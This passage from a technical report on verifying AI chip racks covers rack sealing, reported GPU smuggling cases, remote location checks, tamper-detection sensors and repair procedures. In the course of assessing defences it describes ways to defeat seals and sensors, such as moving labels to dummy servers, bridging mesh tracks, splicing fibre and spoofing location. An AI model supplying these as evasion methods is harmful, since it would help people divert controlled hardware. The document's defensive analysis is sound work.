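The last three steps would take a rack out of service for perhaps a day, which would cost less than 1% of the rack's price. A team that closed four racks a day would need almost a year to close 1,389, so a large site would need several teams or would run partly unsealed for months. Sealing racks in groups of eight would require fewer closures, but one late tray would delay the whole group.

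For domestic regulation, it is probably enough to seal the rack on site and check it against the factory's records. Rival states should add the sample examination at a joint facility. For export control, the verifier should start at the factory, because a rack that goes missing in transit never reaches the site to be sealed.

### Whether weight keeps a rack in place

In the May 2025 interview, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that smuggling was impractical because the systems were too heavy and large to move across borders easily. Their weight and size do make it hard to carry off a whole rack without being seen, but they are much less of an obstacle to someone who has time to take it apart.

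A Lenovo compute tray is 77 centimetres long, 44 wide and 4.4 thick, and weighs about as much as a heavy suitcase. All 27 trays together weigh 675 kilograms, which is within an ordinary van's load limit. The trays would need a cabinet, copper spine, power and coolant at their destination, but none of these contains a GPU, and a buyer could obtain them separately.

Smugglers seem to prefer smaller servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes claims from six unnamed sources, first published by The Information in December 2025. The sources said that shell companies set up complete data centres in Southeast Asia and let contractors from NVIDIA's manufacturing partners inspect them. Smugglers then took the sites apart and moved the servers to China in suitcases. According to the sources, they preferred servers with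 eight GPUs to the NVL72 because the smaller machines were easier to hide. NVIDIA said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea seemed far-fetched.

This preference does not rule out moving a whole rack, though. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips, made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, had been installed in a Shanghai data centre. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) says the evidence was serial numbers in Chinese documents, which Gigabyte matched to a machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the system as a GB300 NVL72 but says Gigabyte was still investigating whether it was the rack shipped to the Malaysian customer.

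Gigabyte says it shipped the racks under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), and Chinese records list a GB300 NVL72 as security for a $14 million loan. Gigabyte doesn't know how the hardware got to China, so it isn't clear whether the rack travelled whole or in pieces. If the serial numbers do belong to the machine in Shanghai, the rack's weight didn't keep it in Malaysia, whichever way it travelled.

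Huang has since changed his position. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes computers containing NVIDIA's chips are being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The enclosure can make the rack's weight a better protection against theft by stopping the trays from sliding out. With the front closed, a thief has to break the seal or move the whole cabinet, which weighs about 1.5 tonnes and requires lifting equipment and a clear route to a loading dock. That should be noticeable in a hall with guards or cameras. If the owner is the thief and nobody is watching, the weight is little obstacle because the owner can hire a forklift.

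### Dummy servers and moved labels

A seal also has to be on the right machine. The U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, about an indictment unsealed in March 2026, describes how inspectors could be shown the wrong machine. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. They say a shipping company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

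The group is said to have filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the missing servers, to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Some of the dummies later reappeared for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that visit, surveillance cameras recorded two men removing labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes.

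Senator Elizabeth Warren's June 2026 letter to NVIDIA, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), also lists a case involving exports and attempted exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips, and another involving shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 GPUs to China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Documented cases account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

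An ordinary sticker would therefore be a poor seal, as would any seal that someone can lift off intact and put on another cabinet. The seal should break when removed and have a pattern too irregular to copy. Inspectors should also tie the seal to the hardware by recording its pattern together with the GPUs' signed replies.

A dummy rack is most likely to go unnoticed in a warehouse, where nobody expects it to run. To pass the test under load, a replica of an NVL72 would have to draw about 120 kilowatts, heat the coolant and produce 72 valid signatures. A heater could imitate the power use, but the signatures require real GPUs or stolen keys. The verifier should therefore not count stored racks as inspected until someone has powered them up. If that isn't practical where they are stored, the verifier can take a random sample to a site where it is.

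The alleged scheme also shows the limits of a single successful inspection. In the phantom data centres that The Information's sources described, the GPUs were real and working when the contractors came. A good seal applied that day would have recorded the later dismantling, but inspectors would have learned of it only if they came back or a sensor could still send an alarm.

### NVIDIA's location checks

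NVIDIA has also begun to rely on remote checks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), it uses signal delay, like the location check described earlier, and data from the servers.

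Such a check works well for detecting a long move. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a GPU there couldn't reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than 25 milliseconds, even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light. A GPU in Kuala Lumpur could reply in a millisecond or two.

The check is much less useful over short distances. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Voltgrid News adds that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, and that NVIDIA has not given a starting date for the requirement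 or a list of the chips it covers.

A rack seal and a location check make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The seal makes it harder to open a GPU and extract its signing key without leaving a trace, and the location check can show that a sealed rack has moved when no inspector is nearby. A rack has to be switched off before it can be moved, so the verifier should treat a long gap in its responses as a reason to visit. These measures would have been more useful in the Malaysian case than the customer's written assurances, which Gigabyte requires but can't enforce once a rack has shipped.

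Neither measure shows who is using the GPUs. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A rack rented out in this way could pass every location check with its seal intact. To find out about the remote user, the verifier would need the operator's customer records or a gateway on the rack's network links.

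## Detecting entry into a cabinet-sized space

A sealed cabinet helps the verifier only if they find out when someone gets into it. Damage to the wall may go unnoticed until the next inspection, but a sensor can report an entry within seconds and trigger an automatic response. The sensors with the best record protect objects the size of a circuit card, while a rack is hundreds of times larger and full of hot, vibrating machinery.

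All these sensors compare new measurements with a reference taken while both parties trust the hardware, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a set threshold. A low threshold catches smaller intrusions but produces more false alarms, and even rare false alarms add up across a site with 1,389 racks. If each rack took one reading a second, limiting the site to one false alarm a month would require a false-alarm rate below one in 3.6 billion readings.

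### How much wall there is to watch

FIPS 140, the US standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys, has four levels, and the top two require a device to detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at the highest level, sold by IBM and Private Machines.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) describes two certified products. IBM's 4767, certified at level four, is a card that plugs into a server and has a sensing mesh around its circuits. Amazon's key-management appliance has level-three physical security and fills a whole metal chassis, but the only sensor mentioned in the public documents is a switch that erases the keys, which is much simpler than IBM's mesh.

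A half-length server card measures about 17 by 11 centimetres, so a mesh over both faces would cover 0.037 square metres. A research envelope called B-TREPID is smaller, at 18.5 by 9 centimetres, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022).

| Surface | Area (square metres) | Area per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-TREPID envelope | 0.017 | Not applicable |
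| Both faces of a half-length card | 0.037 | Not applicable |
| One compute tray | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 18 compute trays | 14.1 | 0.20 |
| 18 compute trays and nine switch trays of the same size | 21.2 | 0.29 |
| Rack cabinet | 9.4 | 0.13 |

The tray areas use Lenovo's dimensions, which are slightly smaller than the rounded ones used earlier. The cabinet has about 250 times the area of the card and 560 times that of the envelope. A cabinet 1.1 metres deep instead of 1.2 would have 8.8 square metres of wall, which hardly changes the comparison.

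One rack wall needs a third less sensing material than 18 tray walls, but a gap in it exposes more GPUs. If manufacturing leaves an average of one usable gap per 100 square metres, a rack wall has about a 9% chance of containing at least one, which would expose all 72 GPUs. The 18 tray walls together have about a 13% chance, but each gap would expose only four GPUs.

### Switches, light sensors and cameras

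The simplest sensor is a switch pressed against each door and removable panel. When a door or panel moves a few millimetres, an electrical contact opens and a controller records the time. This threshold distance has to be large enough that a vibrating door doesn't trip the switch, but small enough that nobody can slip a tool through the gap and hold the switch closed. A switch works about as well on a cabinet as on a small box, and heat, metal clutter and replaced trays hardly affect it.

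If the inside of the enclosure is always dark, a light sensor might detect a hole drilled through the panel, which a switch would miss. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) includes light and pressure sensors among the options for nuclear inspectors. To keep the inside dark, an NVL72 would need covers over its indicator lights, and the bent air ducts would have to keep out room light. An intruder could still avoid triggering the sensor by working in the dark. Pressure sensors need a nearly airtight cabinet, so they would suit only the design that cools its air inside the wall.

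Smartt and Gastelum also warn that an intruder may be able to restore the original conditions afterwards. Once a door is closed again, a switch gives the same reading as before it was opened. The sensor must therefore keep a record that the intruder can't erase and the verifier can authenticate.

Cameras film the space around the rack, and software raises an alarm when a frame differs enough from earlier ones. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a five-metre stretch of aisle has one pixel for every 1.3 millimetres, so it can easily show a person with a drill but can't reliably show a one-millimetre hole. Permitted work also sets off the alarm, so someone has to check the footage against the repair schedule.

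When racks stand in a row, a camera in the aisle cannot see their side panels. These panels are hard to reach, but the prover could open a neighbouring rack for repair and drill through from there. The verifier should therefore put sensors on the side panels.

Petrie and Aarne expect that continuous video, already commonly used to monitor nuclear materials, would be fairly simple to adapt. However, the prover owns the building and could try to feed the verifier an old recording. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) point out that it is hard to prove that footage is live and comes from the right place. A camera that signs its images helps only if its case is secure.

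### Conductive meshes

A mesh can detect a drilled hole that a switch misses. In the version that measures resistance, a thin metal track winds back and forth across the whole wall, and a circuit sends a small current through it. Cutting the track stops the current. A careful attacker can bridge a short stretch with a jumper wire before cutting it, but this slightly changes the track's resistance. The threshold for detecting a change in resistance must therefore be smaller than the jumper's effect and larger than ordinary drift.

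Detecting a jumper by the change in track resistance is much harder at rack size. With a track every millimetre, the B-TREPID envelope would need about 17 metres of track and the cabinet 9.4 kilometres. A jumper that bypassed ten centimetres of track would lower the envelope's resistance by 0.6%, but the cabinet's by only about 0.001%. Copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% per degree, so a temperature shift of three thousandths of a degree would change the cabinet's resistance by the same amount.

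The remedy is to divide the wall into short tracks and compare neighbouring ones, which warm up together. If each track covered the area of the B-TREPID envelope, the cabinet would have about 560 sections. That seems feasible with automated manufacturing, but every section needs a connection that can fail or give an attacker a way in.

The other common method measures capacitance, the amount of charge that two nearby conductors hold at a given voltage. A thin insulator separates two layers of electrodes. Drilling removes some of the metal, and pushing in a metal probe disturbs the electric field between the layers. A circuit measures the capacitance of many electrode pairs and raises an alarm when any pair's capacitance changes too much.

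A five-millimetre hole would remove about 1/850 of the area of B-TREPID's envelope but only 1/480,000 of a cabinet's, so a single measurement of the whole cabinet wall would be useless. B-TREPID has two layers of 16 electrodes, and covering a cabinet at the same density would take about 18,000 electrodes.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has tried a coarser approach with conductive fabric, which it wants to wrap around whole containers. *Development of a Whole Container Seal* (2014) treats the fabric as a continuous grid of resistors. Electrodes at regular intervals connect to a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that measures small differences in resistance, and uneven values reveal a tear. In tests on fabric samples, how accurately the system located damage depended on the distance between electrodes. A rack would need about 940 electrodes at ten-centimetre spacing.

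*Potential Applications for a Conductive Fabric Seal* (Pickett, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) reports that Oak Ridge had not yet put a prototype through its planned field trial or an outside vulnerability review. The fabric is the conductive sensor closest to the right size, but its performance on samples doesn't show how small a hole it could detect on a hot rack. The doors would also need their own pieces of fabric, with switches or overlapping edges to protect the joints.

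### Enclosures that generate a key

An ordinary mesh needs constant power. If its battery runs out, nobody can tell whether someone opened the enclosure while the mesh was off. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this problem by deriving a secret key from small manufacturing differences that nobody can copy exactly.

When the device starts, a circuit checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits. It then measures the capacitances and converts their differences into bits. Stored correction data remove small errors, so an undamaged enclosure produces the same key each time. The device uses this key to decrypt its software or data. Drilling through the enclosure while the power is off should cause more errors than the correction can repair, which would prevent the device from recovering the key.

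*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes foils with two electrode layers between two layers of shielding. The design includes faster checks for use while the device is running. These matter because Petrie and Aarne think generating the key could take seconds, whereas other active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

Petrie and Aarne raise two further problems. First, the key passes through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, so an attacker who reached those circuits without damaging the envelope might read it there. Second, losing the key has to make the GPU useless. If the key protects only the GPU's firmware, one leaked copy of that firmware could let the prover restart every GPU it had broken into.

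*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* reports measurements of 50 envelopes and 115 flat covers, which protect one side of a circuit board. Applying these results to a cabinet-sized cover would be an extrapolation. The air leaving a GB200 rack may be 15°C warmer than the air entering it, so different parts of the wall would drift by different amounts and cause more errors.

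In a rack, this technology would be better used as a small envelope around the controller that reads all the other sensors. The controller is about the right size, and an attacker who altered it could silence every alarm. The envelope would protect the keys the controller uses to sign its reports.

### Optical fibre and walls that show damage

Optical fibre can seal a door or cover a whole wall. For a door, an inspector threads a loop of it through the handle and frame and joins the ends in a sealed body. An active seal keeps sending light around the loop and records when the light stops arriving. To protect a wall, the manufacturer embeds a long fibre in the panel so that a drill is likely to cut it.

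At five-millimetre spacing, a rack wall would need about 1.9 kilometres of fibre. Ordinary telecommunications fibre loses well under a decibel over that distance, so the length is manageable. The bigger problems are that a thin needle could pass between the strands and that a skilled attacker could splice a cut fibre back together. A good splice may lose less than 1% of the light. To detect it, the system would have to respond to losses that small, which bending or heating the panel could also cause.

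Fibre has an advantage over conductive mesh because the rack's large electric currents and radio noise don't affect the light. Sending short pulses and timing their reflections can also show where a splice lies along the fibre. Each removable panel should have its own fibre, so that opening one panel for a repair doesn't interrupt the fibres in the others.

Nuclear laboratories have built fibre enclosures for a very similar purpose. *Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure For Use Within A Nuclear Weapons Monitoring Regime* describes work by Britain's nuclear weapons establishment and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on protecting warheads or monitoring equipment. In *Fiber Optic Tamper Indicating Enclosure (TIE)*, Anheier, Benz and colleagues (2015) report that they changed their design after exercises and expert advice. Their passive enclosure protects an inspector's equipment in a building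 the other side controls.

Some walls show tampering without a sensor. The cabinets of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, have a powder-coated finish that makes repairs easier to see. Drilling into anodised aluminium breaks its oxide layer and exposes the different metal underneath. Smartt and Gastelum also describe shrink-wrap with overlapping printed patterns, which inspectors compare with a reference photograph. On a rack, the wrap would block the air openings and doors.

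An inspector can also examine bare metal with an eddy-current probe. The probe induces small currents in the surface, and a drilled, plugged or rewelded spot changes them. The inspector compares the results with an earlier scan of the same panel. This would work on an ordinary steel rack enclosure, but the inspector must be able to reach the whole surface, and the method gives no warning between visits.

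Some small seals don't work at this scale. Smartt and Gastelum doubt that embedding hematite particles, whose pattern shifts when someone cuts into the material, would be feasible on a large cabinet panel. In a busy data hall, a technician's trolley can also scratch painted walls, and an inspector then has to explain the scratch.

The IAEA's experience also shows why passive walls may not be enough. Schanfein, Denslow and Larimer (2018) argue in *Active Tamper Detection for Secure Enclosures* that relying on visible traces of tampering is acceptable in a building the inspecting organisation controls, but more problematic for equipment left elsewhere, as a treaty verifier's would be.

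### Measuring the interior by radio

Radio sensing needs no mesh around the object. One antenna inside a metal case transmits, and another receives the signal after it bounces off the walls and contents. Changing the contents changes how the reflections add up. The sensor measures signal strength at many frequencies and compares it with a reference measurement.

Staat and colleagues calculate the difference at each frequency as

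*d* = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²),

where *a* is the present signal strength and *b* the reference. Equal strengths give zero. A 10% increase gives about 0.0045, and doubling the strength gives 0.2. The formula stops the strongest frequencies from dominating the result. The sensor averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

The first test used an empty aluminium box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 centimetres. A robot lowered needles through holes in the lid while the system took measurements at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once the needle was 16 millimetres inside the box.

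The second test used a running server measuring 45 by 76 by 9 centimetres. For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a one-millimetre needle to a depth of four centimetres, while the server's processor load alternated between zero and 100%. The fans and temperature changes also altered the radio signal, so before the test the researchers took 300 readings under varying loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

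With a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. A radio system with transceivers costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. These results are impressive for a working computer, but the 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could have inserted the needle at 170 positions. If the needle had gone undetected at the other 53, the laboratory instrument would have detected it at only about two-thirds of the 170.

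The test had no false alarms because the researchers chose the threshold so that none of the normal readings would cause one. Even if a threshold chosen in advance had produced no false alarms in ten days, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.3 a day. Across 1,389 racks, that would be more than 400 false alarms a day.

Staat and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the signal less than their metal needles. The time each measurement takes might also help an attacker. A single reading took a quarter of a second with the laboratory equipment and 0.7 seconds with the cheap system, and the researchers averaged ten readings at a time. That is fast enough to detect someone opening a door, but it may be too slow for the system to erase a key before a prepared probe reaches it.

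### Fans, forged signals and a reflecting board

A later experiment shows that a single fan can cause serious problems for detection. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) inserted a 0.3-millimetre needle two centimetres deep at 250 positions in a desktop computer measuring 43 by 43 by 20.5 centimetres. With seven gigahertz of bandwidth they detected the needle at every position, but they also wanted a system that used only 20 megahertz, which would make interference and radio licensing easier to manage.

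The researchers added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two ways of reflecting the signal. With the reflectors set at random and the fan off, the narrowband system missed about 24% of the needles and raised no false alarms. With the fan on, 83% of normal readings triggered false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold eliminated these, but the system then missed 77% of the needles.

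The researchers next searched for the reflector setting that kept the signal steadiest while the fan ran. With the original threshold, false alarms fell to 2.4% and missed needles to 20%. Raising the threshold slightly eliminated the false alarms but increased missed needles to 22.8%. This was a large improvement, but at a 2.4% false-alarm rate, a rack taking one reading a minute would still raise about 35 false alarms a day.

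A rack may not need the narrowband version. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded cabinets that block signals from one kilohertz to ten gigahertz, which includes the band Staat and colleagues used. A radio sensor inside could therefore use that whole band with little effect on equipment outside. The jammers in MIRI's cheaper enclosure could pause during each reading.

The reflecting board also makes forgery harder. An attacker who built a replica of the computer could learn how a needle changes the signal and then transmit a signal to cancel that change. Random reflector settings make the canceling signal unpredictable. In the frequency range where the reflectors had the most effect, the researchers' simulated attack hid fewer than 10% of the needles.

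PHYSEC already sells a radio tamper-sensing product, *SEAL*, for enclosures and remote equipment. The server, desktop and container experiments come from overlapping teams, and PHYSEC employs one of the researchers behind them. An independent test on a rack would therefore be much more valuable to two rival states than another test by the same group, though these ties don't make the existing results wrong.

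### A test in a steel container

The experiment closest in size to a rack used a container with more than 17 times the volume of an NVL72 cabinet. Tobisch and colleagues' steel container was 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, with empty steel drums inside. They wanted to let a verifier monitor nuclear warheads remotely without trusting the prover's sensors.

The setup has 20 small aluminium mirrors, each with a motor that can turn it to 200 positions. The verifier visits once, sets the mirrors to many random combinations of positions, and secretly records the radio response to each. After leaving, the verifier sends one of these combinations to the prover, who has to turn the mirrors and return the measured response quickly. If the contents haven't moved, the response should match the one the verifier recorded. The verifier then discards that combination and its recorded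 response so that the prover can't reuse the answer.

Over four weeks, the normal responses stayed far more similar to their references than to responses from other mirror positions. On average, moving a drum by about one millimetre changed the response by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal readings would exceed a three-standard-deviation threshold, or about two a day at one query a minute. The verifier could check again before raising an alarm, since a real movement would still show up in the second reading.

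A prover might try to train a neural network to predict the responses and then open the container. Tobisch and colleagues tried this with up to 1.28 million examples and failed against 16 to 20 mirrors. They estimate by extrapolation that an attack on 20 mirrors would need about 11 million examples, or around eight weeks of continuous measurement. For a rack that stays sealed for years, the verifier would need more mirrors or a way to keep the prover from collecting that many examples.

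This method also eases the prover's distrust of the verifier's sensors. That distrust is reasonable for a radio receiver because, as Thiergart and colleagues warn, states can extract secrets from a machine's emissions. The prover operates the receiver and returns only 100 signal strengths per query, so it can check how much information leaves. The secret combinations protect the verifier from forged answers.

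The mirror frame is too wide for a rack. The reflecting board might replace it. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest using such boards for remote challenges but didn't test this. A working computer is also much harder to measure than a container of still, empty drums.

### What a running rack would change

Fans are probably the greatest difficulty for radio sensing, because the GB200's trays and power shelves both use them. The trays' metal cases would hide some of the fans' movement, but they would also keep out most of the radio signal, so the sensor would mainly monitor the gaps between the trays and the outer wall. That is enough to detect someone entering through the wall, but probably not a change inside a tray.

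The gaps between the trays and the enclosure may be too narrow for radio sensing to monitor well. Staat and colleagues note that sensing is weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall. In a ten-centimetre gap, the weak zones on both sides would take up 7.5 centimetres at 2 gigahertz but only 1.7 centimetres at 9 gigahertz, so higher frequencies would work better. Panels fixed directly to the rack would leave very little space to monitor.

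Two antennas might not be enough either, because the cabinet has about ten times the outer surface area of the server in the ten-day test. Ten pairs of the cheap transceivers would cost only about $100. Most of the expense would come from placing them well and calibrating each rack.

Coolant adds a disturbance that the fan-cooled computers didn't have. Water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, and the amount it absorbs changes with temperature. Metal pipes would shield the liquid from the radio waves, but flexible hoses wouldn't, and the hoses could move when the pumps changed speed. Pumps and fans can also shake a fibre or the layers of a mesh, so the verifier should fix the fibre or mesh firmly to the panels and avoid mounting the panels on the rack's frame.

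Heat affects almost every measurement. Warming a 2.2-metre steel panel by 20°C lengthens it by about half a millimetre, half the distance that the container system could detect in a drum. Staat and colleagues tested with processor temperature swings of more than 20°C, which is encouraging, but they didn't vary the temperature of the room or a coolant supply. Reference readings for a rack should cover idle and full load, the whole permitted range of coolant temperatures, and a restart after a power cut.

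The prover controls the load, so it could run unusual jobs that cause many false alarms, pressure the verifier to raise the threshold, and then enter with less chance of detection. The parties should agree on the permitted operating range before they set the threshold. When a reading falls outside that range, the verifier should check the other sensors.

Replacing a tray can leave a cable a few millimetres from its old position. That could permanently alter the radio response, so someone would have to take a new reference, which would include any device planted during the repair. Switches, meshes and fibres in the outer wall don't have this problem, as long as the technicians close the same panels in the same way.

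| Method | Main disturbance in a running rack | Evidence at cabinet size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches | Vibrating or badly closed panels | Ordinary use on doors and cabinets |
| Cameras | Permitted work in the aisle | Ordinary use in data centres |
| Conductive mesh or fabric | Heat and vibration | Designs for whole containers, with tests on fabric samples |
| Key-generating envelope | Uneven heat | Inferred from circuit-board-sized covers |
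| Optical fibre | Bending, heat and repairs | Enclosures built for nuclear monitoring |
| Radio | Fans, moving hoses and replaced trays | A larger container with still contents, and smaller running computers |

For domestic regulation, door switches, coated panels and the building's cameras are probably enough. A treaty verifier should add fibre to every panel, including the sides and floor, and protect the sensor controller with a key-generating envelope. Fibre is a better first choice than mesh because it is less sensitive to electrical noise and nuclear inspectors have given it serious attention. For export control, the tamper-responsive tray enclosure suggested earlier would need a battery-powered mesh with 47 times the area of the B-TREPID envelope.

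Radio is worth testing as an additional sensor because it might catch an intruder who found a gap in the fibre. It shouldn't be able to erase keys or disable GPUs by itself until it has a much longer record. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once per rack per year, 36 racks would have to run for a month without any. At one per rack per year, a site with 1,389 racks would still have almost four false alarms a day. To show with the same confidence that the whole site would average less than one a month, all 1,389 racks would have to run for three months without any.

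## Replacing failed parts without losing trust in the seal

AI hardware breaks too often for a sealed rack to stay sealed for long. At a plausible failure rate, technicians would open each NVL72 three or four times a year, and a site with 1,389 racks would have nearly 100 openings a week. Every opening gives the prover a legitimate reason to handle the GPUs, so the rules for repairs matter as much as the strength of the enclosure.

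### How often the hardware fails

Large AI companies mostly publish counts of interruptions to training, which are more common than broken parts. The yearly rate per GPU is

interruptions ÷ (GPUs × days ÷ 365).

The usual baseline for failure rates is Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 in 2024, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Lockwood's online notes on reliability list 419 unplanned interruptions, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory. The notes give the share from faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The error makes little difference to the combined yearly rate of GPU and memory faults, which is 9.1% per GPU if the count is right and 8.2% if the percentage is right.

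*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of its interruptions. GPU memory was the largest cause, with 155 of 678, followed by devices on the PCIe links with 122. Faulty GPU processors caused 50, network switches and cables 36, storage drives 30 and cooling only two.

The most useful record for the NVL72 itself is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. It covers a training run on 6,144 GB300 GPUs, using 64 of the 72 in each rack. The run recovered from 103 interruptions in 20.2 days.

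| Training run | GPUs | Interruptions per GPU per year, all causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 0.17 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 0.10, if each server had eight GPUs |
| Reflection's Beam | 6,144 | 0.30 |

The GB300 figure is high partly because it includes software faults, such as expired login credentials, and power failures that stopped the whole fleet. Meta's figures also vary widely. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 0.29 per GPU per year, almost three times the rate in their 32,000-GPU job.

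Reflection's engineers describe hardware faults including failed network cards, GPU memory errors and NVLink faults, which they mostly traced to the switch chips. The failure modes they describe do not include coolant leaks. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 B200 GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers, logged 17 faults, five of which were NVLink errors. NVLink errors made up only 1.7% of faults in the older record it uses for comparison, but five faults are too few to give a reliable rate.

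*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) found that the copper spine in the first GB200 racks was still unreliable after long test runs, and that operators lacked good tools for diagnosing it. As of August 2025, it reported, nobody had completed a large training run on these racks. Reflection's three-week run suggests that reliability has since improved, at least on the GB300.

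### From failures to openings

Many failures don't require anyone to touch the hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two estimates. Restarting the job on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarts could resolve 73%. The remaining 77% or 27% needed a reset, repair or replacement. Operators can often reset a machine remotely, so these shares are upper limits on the failures that require physical access.

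Applying them to Llama 3's 9.1% gives between 2.5% and 7% per year for GPUs and their memory. Network cards, drives and switches add to this. A working rate of 5% per GPU per year for all repairs inside the seal therefore seems reasonable, though new racks could fail more often. If 27% of Reflection's interruptions needed physical repairs, its rate would be about 8%.

If *r* is this rate and every repair needs its own opening, a rack has 72*r* openings a year on average. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance that the rack stays closed for the whole year is

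*e*^(−72*r*).

| Repairs per GPU per year | Openings per rack per year | Chance that a rack stays closed for a year | Openings per week at 1,389 racks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7 | 49% | 19 |
| 2.5% | 1.8 | 17% | 48 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 2.7% | 96 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 0.07% | 192 |

At the 5% rate, technicians would need to open a boundary around eight racks about 29 times a year. This is a strong argument against sealing large groups of racks together unless technicians can reach one rack without entering the space around the others.

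Some machines fail repeatedly, so failures are not really independent. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. More racks would therefore stay closed than the formula predicts, while a few would need many visits.

It also helps to seal racks only after their early faults have appeared. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) states that engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring problems. They also found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Running a rack normally for a few weeks before permanently sealing it could avoid many openings, although the prover would have easier access until then.

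### Swapping a compute tray

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* and *Install a compute tray to the rack* explain how to swap a GB300 tray. A verifier could add its own checks to these instructions as follows.

| Stage | What the technician does | What the inspector checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose | Tries a restart and saves the tray's logs | The fault is real, and the parts match the last record |
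| Remove | Powers off the tray, unplugs its cables and slides it out | Only one bay is open, with nothing added to the connectors behind it |
| Drain | Blows out the coolant and fills the tray with nitrogen | The tray stays in view |
| Store | Takes out the drives and bags the tray | The serial numbers match, and the tray and drives go into a jointly locked store |
| Replace | Fills the spare with coolant and slides it in | The spare comes from an agreed pool, with its seal intact |
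| Attest | Starts the tray and verifies its firmware | Every GPU signs a fresh challenge with an expected key |
| Reseal | Runs a load test and closes the bay | The new seals and sensor references are on record |

The inspector should make the first check before anyone opens the rack. Lenovo's *Compute tray problems* explains that the tray's management controller can export a parts inventory, an event log and sensor readings. The inspector can compare these with the last trusted copy. But the controller belongs to the prover, who could falsify the log, so the inspector should also try to reproduce the fault.

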